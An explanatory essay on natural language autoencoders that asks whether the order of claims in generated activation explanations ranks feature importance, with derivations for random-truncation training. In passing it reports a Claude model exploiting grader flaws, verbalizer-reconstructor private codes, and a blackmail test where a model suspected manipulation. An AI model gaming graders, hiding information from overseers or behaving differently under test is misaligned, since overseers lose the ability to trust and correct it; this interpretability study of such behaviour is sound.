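# Does the Order of Claims in a Generated Explanation Show Which Features Matter Most?

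## Generated explanations and the question of their order

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In 2026 researchers introduced a new kind of tool for this work, a language model that takes the internal state of another language model as input and describes it in English. A typical description is a few short paragraphs long and makes several separate claims. People who read many of these descriptions will want to know which claims matter most, and the order of the claims is the obvious clue. Whether the order is a reliable guide depends on how the tool learned to arrange its claims and on what "matter most" means.

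### From activation to text and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers, a vector called the *activation*. The activation encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it, but a person can't interpret the raw numbers just by looking at them.

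*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn such vectors into prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes an explanation of it, and the *reconstructor* predicts the activation from that explanation alone. If the prediction is close to the original vector, the explanation must have contained much of the vector's information.

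The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, the model under study. The researchers rescale an activation and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt where a word's numerical representation would normally go. They use the prompt to request four or five snippets of text describing the vector. The verbalizer draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so two runs on the same activation usually give different texts. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) converts its state at the last token into the predicted vector.

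One of the published examples comes from Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, where the team works. The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer wrote five paragraphs. They cover, in order, a comic poem about an animal, a collection of playful verse, some amateur writing exercises, a familiar joke template, and the final token with what should follow it. All five mention a rabbit, and the model goes on to use "rabbit" as its rhyme. The third paragraph also quotes a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt, and the fifth wrongly gives the last word of the line as "rabbit". Here, a *claim* is any statement that could be true or false on its own, such as the statement that the text is a comic poem.

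### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Write $h$ for an activation, $z$ for an explanation, $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor. Training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the loss depends only on the activation's direction. For each activation, they sample an explanation, have the reconstructor predict the vector from it, and add up the squared differences between the prediction and the original across all coordinates. The loss is the average of these sums over explanations and activations.

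A raw squared error is hard to interpret, so they report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the error with that of a lazy baseline. The baseline always guesses the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means that the explanations did no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means exact recovery.

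Suppose, for example, that an NLA is tested on two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it, so the denominator of the FVE is 0.5. If the reconstructor predicts (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32. These average to 0.20, so the FVE is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6. Against the same baseline, the first activation alone would score 0.84 and the second 0.36. The FVE for a whole NLA is an average of this kind, so it doesn't show how well any particular explanation did.

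### Two stages of training

Plain copies of the target model make a poor starting point because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a *warm start*. They cut passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token of each, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize the passage under a prompt that already asks for the features in order of importance. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

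The second stage drops the summaries and trains both models directly on the loss. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the true activation from the verbalizer's text. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled words, and gradients cannot pass back through the sampling. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of explanations for the same activation, the reward for each is the negative of its squared error, and training makes the better ones in the group more probable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used this method on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with eight explanations per activation, a limit of 150 tokens per explanation, and 500 rounds of training.

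The loss does not require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while their FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting both guard against this. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with its probabilities just after the warm start. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one probability distribution moves away from another. The verbalizer may change how it writes, but each change has to improve reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

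After this stage, the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. The starting level varies a good deal between projects. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports 0.53 at the start of reinforcement learning and about 0.78 after 800 steps.

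The reward is a single number for the whole explanation, with no term for individual claims or their positions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the bullet points of finished explanations, FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend little on the order of the claims.

### Why a reader wants a ranking

The most obvious reason is length. The Claude NLAs generate around 500 tokens for every activation, and each activation belongs to a single token of the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at transcripts of about ten thousand tokens. At that limit, the verbalizer would generate about five million tokens of explanation, too many for anyone to read with equal care.

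The explanations also contain false claims, like the white jacket, which look the same as the true ones. None of the claims has a weight. A sparse autoencoder, the older tool for the same job, breaks an activation into a weighted sum of features from a learned dictionary, so a reader can at least sort the features by their coefficients. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, advises reading for themes rather than single claims and checking findings by other means. This is sensible, but it leaves the reader to decide which themes are the main ones.

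*Random truncation* is a proposed training method in which the reconstructor sees only a *prefix* of the explanation, the part before a random cut. The reconstructor sees early claims more often than late ones, so the verbalizer should earn more reward by putting the claims most useful for reconstruction first.

Two trained examples exist, both from a developer who publishes as syvb. *NLA ordered-features* is a proof of concept on Qwen3-8B that lists about ten features and makes the cut between two of them. *NLA v3* uses the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and makes the cut after 1 to 120 tokens, with each length equally likely. When a visitor clicks a token on its demonstration page, the page shows the FVE recovered from the first line, from the first two lines, and so on.

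Neither release systematically evaluates the order, but *NLA v3* remarks on what happens when an artificial direction, such as one for sycophancy, is added to an activation. The trait typically enters the list when the added vector is about 0.3 times as long as the activation, and it reaches the first line when the two are about equally long. This informal evidence suggests that a feature's position depends on how much of the vector it takes up. That is encouraging if "important" means taking up more of the vector, but it is little evidence for other meanings of the word.

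### Three meanings of "important"

*Reconstruction importance* is how much a claim helps reconstruct the activation. One can estimate it by deleting the claim and measuring how much the error rises. It is the only kind of importance that random truncation rewards directly.

*Causal importance* is how much the feature named in a claim changes what the model does. Measuring it requires intervening on the model. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as their benchmark. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active in an intermediate step before the model answered Austin. When the experimenters suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered Sacramento.

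NLA explanations allow a similar test. In the couplet example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit theme to a mouse theme throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time. This is causal evidence for the theme, but it can't be used to rank the five paragraphs because the edit changed all of them at once.

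Šekrst and Geld give an example in which the two kinds of importance differ. In their example, an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The claim about vocabulary may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, in which case the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, even though it describes what the model is doing. Under random truncation, the vocabulary would presumably come first and the decision last. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) similarly distinguishes how much the reconstruction changes when someone flips a claim from how much the model itself would change.

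Importance can also mean *relevance to an auditor*, a person or program checking a model for a specific problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, the auditor had to find out that a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was exploiting known flaws in the system that graded its answers. A single mention of those flaws would help that auditor more than any number of accurate remarks about recipes, wherever it appeared in the text and however little of the vector it accounted for.

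Bazzani and Mossing have evidence that reconstruction and relevance can conflict. They tracked several auditing and diagnostic scores over twelve training runs. Every score rose in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but two of the scores declined. One measured whether the explanation revealed the period in which a prose passage was written, and the other whether it named a plausible technique behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem. They suggest that such information helps reconstruction too little, so text that helps more displaces it. They were not studying order, but if they are right, the claims that ordinary training displaces are also the ones that random truncation would push towards the end.

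### Three tests for an order

An order is *well defined* if it is the only best order under some stated measure of importance. There may be no such order if, for example, two claims convey the same information. Whichever comes first then gets the credit, and swapping them does not make the order worse.

The order of claims is *stable* if it recurs when someone samples another explanation of the same activation or retrains the NLA from a different random seed. An order can be stable for uninteresting reasons. A verbalizer that always opens with the genre of the text and closes with the last token would be very stable, but its order would reflect a writing habit. An order can also be unstable even though a best order exists, because training may find a different approximation to it each time.

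An order is *faithful* if it agrees with an independent measure of importance. (Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful if it correctly states the causal role of an activation, which is a stricter requirement for content but doesn't concern order.) The measure has to be independent because the two halves of an NLA are trained together. In an artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known, Dingeto found that NLAs developed private codes, meaning false wording that their own reconstructor relied on but a separately trained one mostly could not use. A claim might therefore rank high with the original reconstructor only because it is part of such a code. There are also three kinds of importance, so an order may be faithful to one and misleading about the other two.

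## Where the order comes from in explanations trained without truncation

Existing NLAs make their claims in a regular order, even though the training reward has no term for order. The couplet explanation from Claude Opus 4.6 began with the kind of text and ended with the final token, and explanations from NLAs for other models usually follow the same order. Much of this order comes from the instructions researchers wrote for the warm-start summaries.

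### The instructions behind the summaries

For each passage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to identify the four or five features a language model would rely on most to predict what follows, and to describe each in roughly 5 to 15 words. The prompt lists possible kinds of feature, such as an unclosed parenthesis, the genre, or a list with an item still missing. It also includes the instruction "Order features by what is most important for predicting the next tokens." The final feature is an exception because it has to describe the very end of the passage. The output template reserves the last slot for the last token, its role and what has to follow it.

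These instructions conflict, because the end of a passage is often the best guide to the next token. In the published example, the passage describes arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off inside a name, after "Annals of the Jos". The next token almost certainly continues "Joseon". Claude listed the unfinished name first, as a title that needs completing. It then listed the sequence of events, the chronicle style and a pattern of quoted speech, followed by the unfinished name again in fifth and last place, as a broken-off word. If the list were a ranking, the same feature would be at both the top and the bottom.

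Claude also never had access to the activation, so where it did rank the features, it was guessing from the text alone which ones would help another model predict the next token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Their prompt for the verbalizer contains no instruction about order, so the verbalizer must learn its order from imitating the summaries or from reinforcement learning.

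Bazzani and Mossing used a shorter version for Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two or three features for each of five positions in 100,000 web documents. After reinforcement learning, the baseline explanations they print still have three paragraphs, and the last paragraph still begins with "Final token".

### Why reinforcement learning leaves the order alone

The penalty for drifting away from the warm start helps to explain this persistence. Write $V_0$ for the verbalizer at the end of the warm start, $r(h,z)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. If the reconstructor stays fixed, a standard result gives the verbalizer with the best balance of reward and penalty:

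$$V^*(z\mid h) \;\propto\; V_0(z\mid h)\, e^{\,r(h,z)/\beta}$$

Now take two explanations, $z$ and $z'$, that contain the same claims in different orders. Their relative probability is

$$\frac{V^*(z\mid h)}{V^*(z'\mid h)} = \frac{V_0(z\mid h)}{V_0(z'\mid h)}\; e^{\,(r(h,z)-r(h,z'))/\beta}$$

If both orders reconstruct the activation equally well, the exponential equals 1 and the odds remain the same as after the warm start, no matter how weak the penalty is.

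Suppose that after the warm start a verbalizer is 100 times as likely to put the final token last as to put it first. If both orders earn the same reward, training leaves that ratio unchanged. But if moving the final token to the front raised the reward by 0.05, and $\beta$ were 0.01, the coefficient Bazzani and Mossing used, the exponential would favor the new order by a factor of about 148, enough to overturn the inherited preference. So the template should survive only if order makes almost no difference to the reward.

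These numbers are only an illustration. In practice, the reconstructor changes during training, training stops early, and the method for open models rescales rewards within each group of explanations. A simpler reason for the order to persist is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen explanations that the verbalizer samples, and a verbalizer that nearly always ends with the final token rarely samples explanations that end differently.

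The shuffling test suggests that order makes very little difference to the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who were looking for hidden codes, also tried other alterations. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French also reduced FVE only slightly, and the reductions did not grow during training. But FVE fell substantially when they compressed an explanation to two or three sentences or removed its contradictory claims. The test can therefore detect a loss of content, and shuffling causes very little.

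The claims may differ in usefulness even if shuffling them doesn't change the score. A reconstructor that added up the contributions of separate claims would give every order the same score, even if nearly all of that score came from one claim. Order could also matter to the verbalizer, which bases each sentence on the ones before it, but shuffling a finished text can't reveal that effect.

The template persisted even when, in one experiment, Bazzani and Mossing added a second reward by having a judge model penalize false claims throughout training. The explanations became vaguer and more hedged, but both of the examples they print still have three paragraphs, and the last paragraph still begins "Final token".

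### The most useful paragraph comes last

The most detailed look at the template is *Some observations about NLA explanations*, an informal write-up on the forum LessWrong. Its author used the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to explain activations at 20,000 random tokens of pretraining text and 20,000 random tokens of chat. Almost all the explanations the author read have three parts of one or two sentences each:

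- The opening part identifies the kind of document and its subject, for example a literary narrative set in the English countryside.
- The middle part quotes some of the surrounding text and comments on it.
- The closing part names the current token and suggests what should come next.

The opening is so regular that 80% of the explanations for chat tokens begin with the word "Structured", compared with 7% of the others. Since the two samples are the same size, an explanation that begins with "Structured" has about a 92% chance of coming from a chat. The word helps distinguish chats from other text but gives almost no information about how one chat differs from another.

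A deletion experiment tested the suspicion that the closing part of the explanation contributed most to the reconstruction. Removing the first two paragraphs together raised the reconstruction error only a little, while removing the last paragraph alone raised it far more. If importance is measured by effect on reconstruction, someone who reads from the top and stops early gets the less important part of the explanation.

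Deletion is an imperfect test here because the reconstructor was trained on explanations that end with the final token. An explanation without that ending is unfamiliar to it, so some of the damage might come from the missing format. Replacing paragraphs with fixed ones from a randomly chosen explanation consistently did more damage than deletion, presumably because the substitutes gave the reconstructor wrong information, but this test doesn't separate the effects of format and content either.

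Other experiments suggest that content is the main reason. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that receives activations from 12 positions. Much of an activation is therefore predictable from the words immediately before it. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA warm-started on only the last paragraph of each summary reached 0.67, compared with 0.70 for one warm-started on full summaries, despite a shorter run of reinforcement learning.

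A developer working with Qwen3-8B found a similar preference by penalizing the verbalizer for every token it wrote. Under the strongest penalty, the explanations usually shrank to the material that the template puts last, either a few words from the end of the input or just the final token.

The value of the closing paragraph probably varies with the token. In the Gemma data, activations at whole words were easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation marks were hard. The author explains that a word like "rhythmic" already indicates most of what the model is processing, while a space can occur almost anywhere. If so, the earlier paragraphs should matter more at a space or a line break, such as the one in the couplet example, and a fixed layout could not rank the claims correctly for both kinds of token.

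By contrast, *NLA Thought Anchors*, another informal study, found that the first sentence had the largest effect on reconstruction. The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. For each sentence in an explanation, the author sampled 40 alternative versions and measured how the outcome changed. The first sentence also had the most influence on whether the explanation contained the correct answer. When Qwen had answered wrongly, importance was spread more evenly across the sentences.

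The results may disagree largely because the methods differ. When the verbalizer writes a different first sentence, the rest of the explanation changes too, so the measured effect of the first sentence includes its influence on everything after it. Deleting a paragraph leaves the others unchanged. The choice of tokens may matter too. One of the positions in the mathematics study was the marker just before the final answer, which is the same in every problem, so naming it can't help the reconstructor tell one problem from another. The deletion result is more relevant to someone deciding which part of a finished explanation to read, but it comes from a single NLA and may not hold for every kind of text.

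### What survives a different warm start

If the template comes from the summaries, changing them should show which inherited patterns last. The researchers who trained the last-paragraph NLA also tried this, using the released training code on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 documents. They changed only the instructions to Claude.

For one NLA, the same sentence was added to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it reliably during the warm start, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in under 100 rounds, about an eighth of the run.

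For another, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, so that it would be harder to cut out. For example, Claude compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 explanations in 1,000 named Carthage, and none expressed affection for it.

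The researchers attribute this to the verbalizer's limit of 150 tokens. A remark that appears in every explanation carries no information about a particular activation and takes up space that could hold something more helpful. This mechanism does not apply to order, because moving a paragraph frees no tokens, and the shuffling test suggests that it changes the reconstruction very little.

In the most revealing change to the summaries, the researchers told Claude to identify the important features and then write false statements related to them. The last feature still had to deal with the end of the text, and Claude almost always quoted the final word correctly, even when everything it wrote about the word was wrong. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new passages into claims and checked each claim against the passage.

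| Warm-start summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but did not remove the false claims, and it made the ordinary NLA less truthful. Reconstruction likely improved despite the false claims for two reasons. The correctly quoted ending supplied much of the information the reconstructor needed, and the false statements still varied with the subject of the passage, so the reconstructor could learn what they tended to accompany. Dingeto's test of a released NLA for a Qwen2.5-7B model is compatible with both reasons. Flipping the most noticeable specific claims showed that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them.

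The layout also stayed the same, at least in the published example. The passage is about exercise and breaks off at "exer". Both NLAs wrote three paragraphs, describing the kind of text first and "exer" last. The ordinary NLA began its last paragraph with "Final token", while the one with false summaries began its own with "The fragment", a phrase that also appears in Claude's false summaries.

These were small NLAs for an older model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often, and 64% of its claims about themes are true, so the rate of false claims may not carry over to larger models. The persistence of the layout is easier to generalize, since it also appears in the explanations for Gemma, Qwen3-8B and Claude.

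### Telling a learned order from an inherited one

An NLA trained with random truncation could inherit its order in the same way. If its explanations open with the genre and close with the final token, the warm start is the obvious explanation. A sensible order among the other claims would be weak evidence too, because Claude had instructions to put the most important features first. The order could look like a ranking of what is in the activation but actually copy Claude's guesses about the text.

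The position of the final token's description is a clearer sign of whether truncation changed the order. The usual template puts this description last, but the deletion experiment suggests that it is often the most useful part for reconstruction. Truncation should therefore move it towards the front, and imitation of the usual summaries couldn't explain that change. But if the developer also rewrote the summaries to begin with the final token, the verbalizer could have learned the new order before truncation started. A researcher therefore needs to know what order the same warm start produces without truncation before attributing an order to truncation.

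## What random truncation rewards

In ordinary NLA training, a verbalizer gains almost no reward by reordering its claims. Random truncation makes order matter, because it often removes claims near the end before they reach the reconstructor. Under some simplifying assumptions, one can calculate exactly which order earns the highest reward. That order depends on how useful the claims are, but also on how long they are and how the developer chooses the cut points.

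### The objective

Write $z_{\le K}$ for the first $K$ tokens of an explanation. The developer picks a truncation distribution, and each training step draws $K$ from it. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trunc}} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\;\mathbb{E}_{K}\left[\lVert h - R(z_{\le K})\rVert^2\right]$$

The verbalizer writes without any information about $K$. If it were given the cutoff, say 20 tokens, it could tailor the text to that length. Instead, it has to write a single text that works as well as possible across all the lengths that might come up. The reconstructor can get $K$ from the length of the prefix it receives.

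Now take an explanation with $n$ claims, and let $t_i$ be the position of the last token of claim $i$. Let $d_0$ be the error when the reconstructor sees no explanation at all, and $d_i$ the error when it sees the first $i$ claims. The marginal gain of claim $i$ is $g_i = d_{i-1} - d_i$. If an unfinished claim contributes nothing, the error after a cut is $d_0$ minus the gains of the claims that are complete at that point. Averaging over the cuts gives

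$$\mathbb{E}_K[\text{error}] = d_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,P(K \ge t_i)$$

So each claim contributes its marginal gain multiplied by the probability that truncation leaves the claim intact. In ordinary training, that probability is 1 for every claim, so the gains add up to $d_0 - d_n$, the improvement from the complete text, and the formula no longer includes the claims' positions.

The verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released generate 130 tokens on average and 150 at most, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). A fixed limit like this discourages longer text, but it doesn't reward the verbalizer for arranging the first 150 tokens in any particular way.

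Under squared error, the best prediction from a prefix is the probability-weighted average of the activations compatible with it, so a claim has a gain only if it moves that average. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), all equally likely. A claim that rules out the last two has no gain, because the average stays at (0, 0) even though half the possibilities are gone. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) makes the general point that explanations can distinguish between sets of activations with identical averages. In Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor models the whole distribution of compatible activations, which rewards the verbalizer for such claims. Combining random truncation with that reward could produce a different order.

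### Why larger gains go first

We assume that all claims have the same length and that the cut always falls between two claims, so we can measure $K$ in claims instead of tokens. We also assume that a claim has the same gain wherever it appears, which is false when claims repeat or build on one another.

Take two neighbours, in positions $i$ and $i+1$, with gains $a$ and $b$. If the cut comes before both or after both, swapping them makes no difference. It matters only when the cut falls exactly between them, because then the reconstructor sees just one of the two. Putting the claim with gain $a$ first therefore improves the expected score by

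$$(a-b)\,P(K=i)$$

This is positive if $a$ is larger than $b$ and the cut sometimes falls there. Any list that doesn't run from the largest gain to the smallest contains at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them improves the score. Repeating such swaps eventually sorts the whole list, so the sorted order is the best one. Items with equal gains can appear in either order.

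For example, suppose three claims have gains of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 in FVE, and the reconstructor is equally likely to receive the first one, two or three of them. The first claim is always included, the second has a 2/3 chance of being included, and the third has a 1/3 chance. If the claims are ordered from largest gain to smallest, the expected score is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.017 = 0.417. In reverse order, it is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25. The full explanation scores 0.50 in either order, so measuring only the FVE of complete explanations would show no difference.

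The incentive to put the more valuable claim first can be very weak when claims have similar value. In a list of ten claims with equally likely cuts, swapping neighbours with gains of 0.06 and 0.04 changes the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The penalty for drifting from the warm start can outweigh that. If the reward were in units of FVE and the penalty had the strength that Bazzani and Mossing used, 0.01, the idealized formula for the best verbalizer would multiply the odds of the better order by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2. If the worse order were ten times as likely as the better one after the warm start, it would still be about eight times as likely after training. In the three-claim example, the best order scores 0.167 more than its reverse, and the same formula multiplies the odds of the best order over its reverse by about 17 million.

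Random truncation should therefore be good at separating very useful claims from nearly useless ones, but two adjacent claims in the middle of a long list may still be in the order the warm start gave them.

### When claims have different lengths

Real claims vary in length, and a cut after a random number of tokens favors short ones. Suppose that claims A and B are neighbours with lengths $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ and that $s$ tokens come before them. Write $S(j)$ for $P(K \ge j)$, the probability that token $j$ survives the cut. A should go first if

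$$g_A\,[S(s+\ell_A) - S(s+\ell_A+\ell_B)] \;>\; g_B\,[S(s+\ell_B) - S(s+\ell_A+\ell_B)]$$

The bracket on the left is the probability that, with A in front, the cut leaves A whole but not B. The one on the right is the same probability with B in front. If every cut point from the first token to the last is equally likely, the brackets are proportional to $\ell_B$ and $\ell_A$, and the condition becomes

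$$\frac{g_A}{\ell_A} > \frac{g_B}{\ell_B}$$

The best order then puts the claims with the highest gain per token first. Scheduling theory has the same rule for a single machine, where running the jobs with the highest weight per hour first minimizes the weighted total of completion times.

Suppose A gains 0.40 in 10 tokens and B gains 0.10 in 4 tokens, with nothing before them. A gains 0.040 per token and B gains 0.025, so A should go first under a uniform cut. But a developer might prefer to make short prefixes much more common, for example by giving the text a fixed 20% chance of ending after each token. Then $P(K \ge j) = 0.8^{\,j-1}$, and B should go first.

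| Truncation distribution | Expected gain with A first | Expected gain with B first |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 1 to 14 tokens | 0.150 | 0.107 |
| $P(K \ge j) = 0.9^{\,j-1}$ | 0.180 | 0.175 |
| $P(K \ge j) = 0.8^{\,j-1}$ | 0.059 | 0.073 |

The two claims are the same in every row. In the last row, the tenth token survives only 13% of the time and the fourth 51% of the time, so the short claim is safer to put first even though A is worth four times as much. The best order switches when the survival rate per token is about 0.87. The activation doesn't change at that point, so which claim comes first depends partly on a training setting and not only on importance.

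With a fixed cut point, the best order of two claims can depend on the text before them. If the cut always comes after exactly 10 tokens, A should go first because it just fits. With one more token before the pair, A no longer fits, so B should go first. Uniform and constant-rate cuts don't have this problem as long as they cover the whole text.

All these results assume that a claim contributes nothing until its last word. If A and B delivered their gains evenly across their tokens, A would go first under any truncation distribution, because each of its tokens adds more. Even the 20% rule would favor A, by 0.186 to 0.147. Real claims probably fall between these two cases, since half a sentence about a poem already reveals that there is a poem.

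Ranking by gain per token penalizes features that take many words to describe. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an explanation with the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that claim and a one-word topic had the same gain, the topic's gain per token would be roughly ten times as high, even though an auditor would care far more about the claim.

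Cutting only between claims removes this bias, because a claim's length no longer affects its chance of being kept. But it also lets a verbalizer raise its score by joining claims together. In the three-claim example, joining all three into one long sentence would earn the full 0.50 at every cut, more than the 0.417 it gets for sorting them. A developer who cuts between claims therefore needs to limit how much a single claim can contain.

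### A training step with a cut

In each training step, the verbalizer still writes a group of explanations for each activation. The training code then draws $K$ and passes only the first $K$ tokens of each explanation to the reconstructor. Both models learn from the resulting errors as before. The reconstructor has to train on prefixes, since one trained only on complete explanations might do badly on prefixes just because the format was unfamiliar.

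All the explanations in a group should be cut at the same point. Suppose one explanation has the three claims above in the best order and another has them in reverse. If the first is cut after one claim and the second is left whole, they score 0.30 and 0.50, and training reinforces the worse order. With a shared cut, the better order scores higher after one or two claims, and the two tie after three.

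When explanations in a group share a cut, the effective weights on cut points no longer match the truncation distribution, because the method for open models rescales rewards within each group. Small differences in one group can then count as much as large differences in another. Near the end of the text, nearly the same claims have appeared in most orders, so the differences are small and rescaling enlarges them. A developer can avoid some of this by scoring each explanation at several cuts and averaging the scores before rescaling. This requires more computation by the reconstructor but no extra text from the verbalizer.

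Text after the cut can't affect the reward, but the standard update still applies the reward to all of an explanation's tokens, including those the reconstructor never received. This raises or lowers the probability of the late tokens at random. The effect averages out to zero but adds noise, so it is better to leave those tokens out of the update. Drawing $K$ before generation and stopping the verbalizer there takes even less compute. With a uniform cut from 1 to 150 tokens, the verbalizer would generate about 75 tokens on average instead of 130.

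Either way, late text gets less training. Under that uniform cut, token 130 counts towards the reward 14% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing used 256 activations per round, or about a million explanations over a whole run. In a run of that size under the 20% rule, only about 18 explanations would reach token 50. What the verbalizer writes beyond that point would come almost entirely from the warm start and from whatever carries over from training on earlier tokens. A reader might take the end of such an explanation for a list of minor features, even though training had hardly affected it.

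### Position as a signal, and pressure on wording

Once strong features tend to come first, the reconstructor can use a feature's position to estimate its strength. Suppose two activations both combine a rabbit feature and a poem feature, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 in one and 0.4 and 0.9 in the other. If the explanations name the features in an arbitrary order, the reconstructor's best prediction is 0.65 for each, with a squared error of 0.125. If the verbalizer always names the stronger feature first, the reconstructor can recover both activations exactly, without any extra text.

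Random truncation favors putting stronger claims first, which would suit a reader who wants a ranking by strength. But the two models could settle on other conventions. Five claims can appear in 120 orders, so their order can carry almost 7 bits of information about anything, such as whether the text is a chat. Truncation discourages a code that puts a weak claim ahead of a much stronger one, because that lowers the score at short prefixes. Rearranging claims with nearly equal gains barely changes the score, so a code could still develop among them.

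Nobody has shown that NLAs use order in this way. The precedents concern wording, such as the private codes that Dingeto found. Two natural changes to the training failed to remove those codes. One change rewarded the verbalizer for statements that the reconstruction depended on, but the score rose only because the verbalizer changed which sentences the metric counted. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a reconstructor learned to work with false statements after a false warm start, so a reconstructor could presumably learn an arbitrary convention about order too.

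Random truncation also works like a length penalty that is steepest at the start of the text and fades towards the end. A filler token at the beginning delays all the claims by one token. Under a uniform cut from 1 to 150, this lowers the expected gain of an explanation with a total gain of 0.70 by 0.70/150, or a little under 0.005. A filler token just before a final claim worth 0.05 lowers it by only 0.0003. Under the 20% rule, one filler token at the beginning removes a fifth of the explanation's expected gain, so even opening with the two words "Final token" would waste much of it.

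Some of this pressure would be welcome, because existing explanations contain many stock phrases. But the text that works best for the reconstructor may be hard for a person to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training even without truncation, and Chen found that writing defects increased during ordinary reconstruction training. Short prefixes would probably make this worse, particularly with a distribution like the 20% rule. The drift penalty works against this decline. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that removing a logarithm from the reward gave much better writing at the same FVE, though training converged more slowly.

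### Other ways to get an ordered explanation

Random truncation for NLAs was one of several ideas in an online discussion of the Qwen3-8B experiment that penalized the verbalizer for every token. The person who suggested it was tentative and warned that it might cause odd compression.

The discussion began with a different proposal, which was to train a series of NLAs with progressively weaker length penalties, starting each from the previous one. The first would learn to write only the few most useful words. The next might begin with the same words, because they use space efficiently, and then add details that the first had no room for, so that its explanation would run from coarse to fine.

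The weak point is that the later stages don't reward keeping the coarse part first. Each NLA is scored on its complete text, so the order would last only if training happened not to change it. That may happen, since the warm-start template survives well in ordinary NLAs.

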